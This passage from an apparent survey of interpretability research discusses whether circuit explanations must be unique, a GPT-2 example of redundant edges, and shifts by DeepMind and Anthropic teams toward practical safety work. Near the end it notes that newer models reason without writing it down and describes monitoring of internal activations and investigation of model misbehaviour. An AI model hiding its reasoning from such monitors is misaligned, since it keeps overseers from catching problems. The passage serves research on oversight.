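### Whether an explanation has to be unique

For some purposes, an explanation only has to let people predict and control what a network does, and several explanations can meet that requirement. Méloux and colleagues point to physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics use different basic quantities but make identical predictions. Chen and colleagues similarly recommend treating a circuit as one of many valid ways to do the task.

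Others want a single account, partly because several incompatible explanations don't feel like understanding. Méloux and colleagues suggest that stricter criteria could help, such as requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and justify any omissions, or to pass several different kinds of test. They also warn that a unique explanation may be unattainable.

Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that individual neurons are already understandable, and reports that 99% to 100% of those in the last layer of an improved image model are easy to interpret. Many researchers instead believe that networks mix unrelated concepts within single neurons, so they train a second model to separate the concepts. If Cammarata is right, the choice of second model would no longer be a source of competing descriptions. Researchers would still need to determine which of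 several circuits made of those neurons a network relies on.

Even people who only want to control a network sometimes need to look for rival explanations of its behaviour. Removing any one of the three important edges that Chen and colleagues identified in GPT-2 left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two cut it to about 31%. An engineer who found one of these edges in a circuit that did the task perfectly, and deleted it to stop the behaviour, would have failed. Testing the circuit alone would not have shown the engineer that the rest of the network could do the task too.

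How much uniqueness matters therefore depends on the planned intervention. Khanzadeh and colleagues' audit of digit networks applied this principle by requiring the surviving explanations to agree only on interventions up to a chosen cost.

Interpretability teams at two leading AI companies have moved towards practical uses of their research. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, report that Google DeepMind's team has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand networks' mechanisms fully. As of December 2026, the Anthropic team gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

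Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may reveal fewer problems. According to Lindsey, this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitoring that inspects a model's internal activations.

The team also investigates why models misbehave, which requires stronger evidence about causes than monitoring does. Engineers can test a monitor on known cases of misbehaviour without knowing which circuit produced them. But an investigator who recommends a change to training has to know whether another cause fits the same evidence, because removing the wrong cause could leave the behaviour in place.
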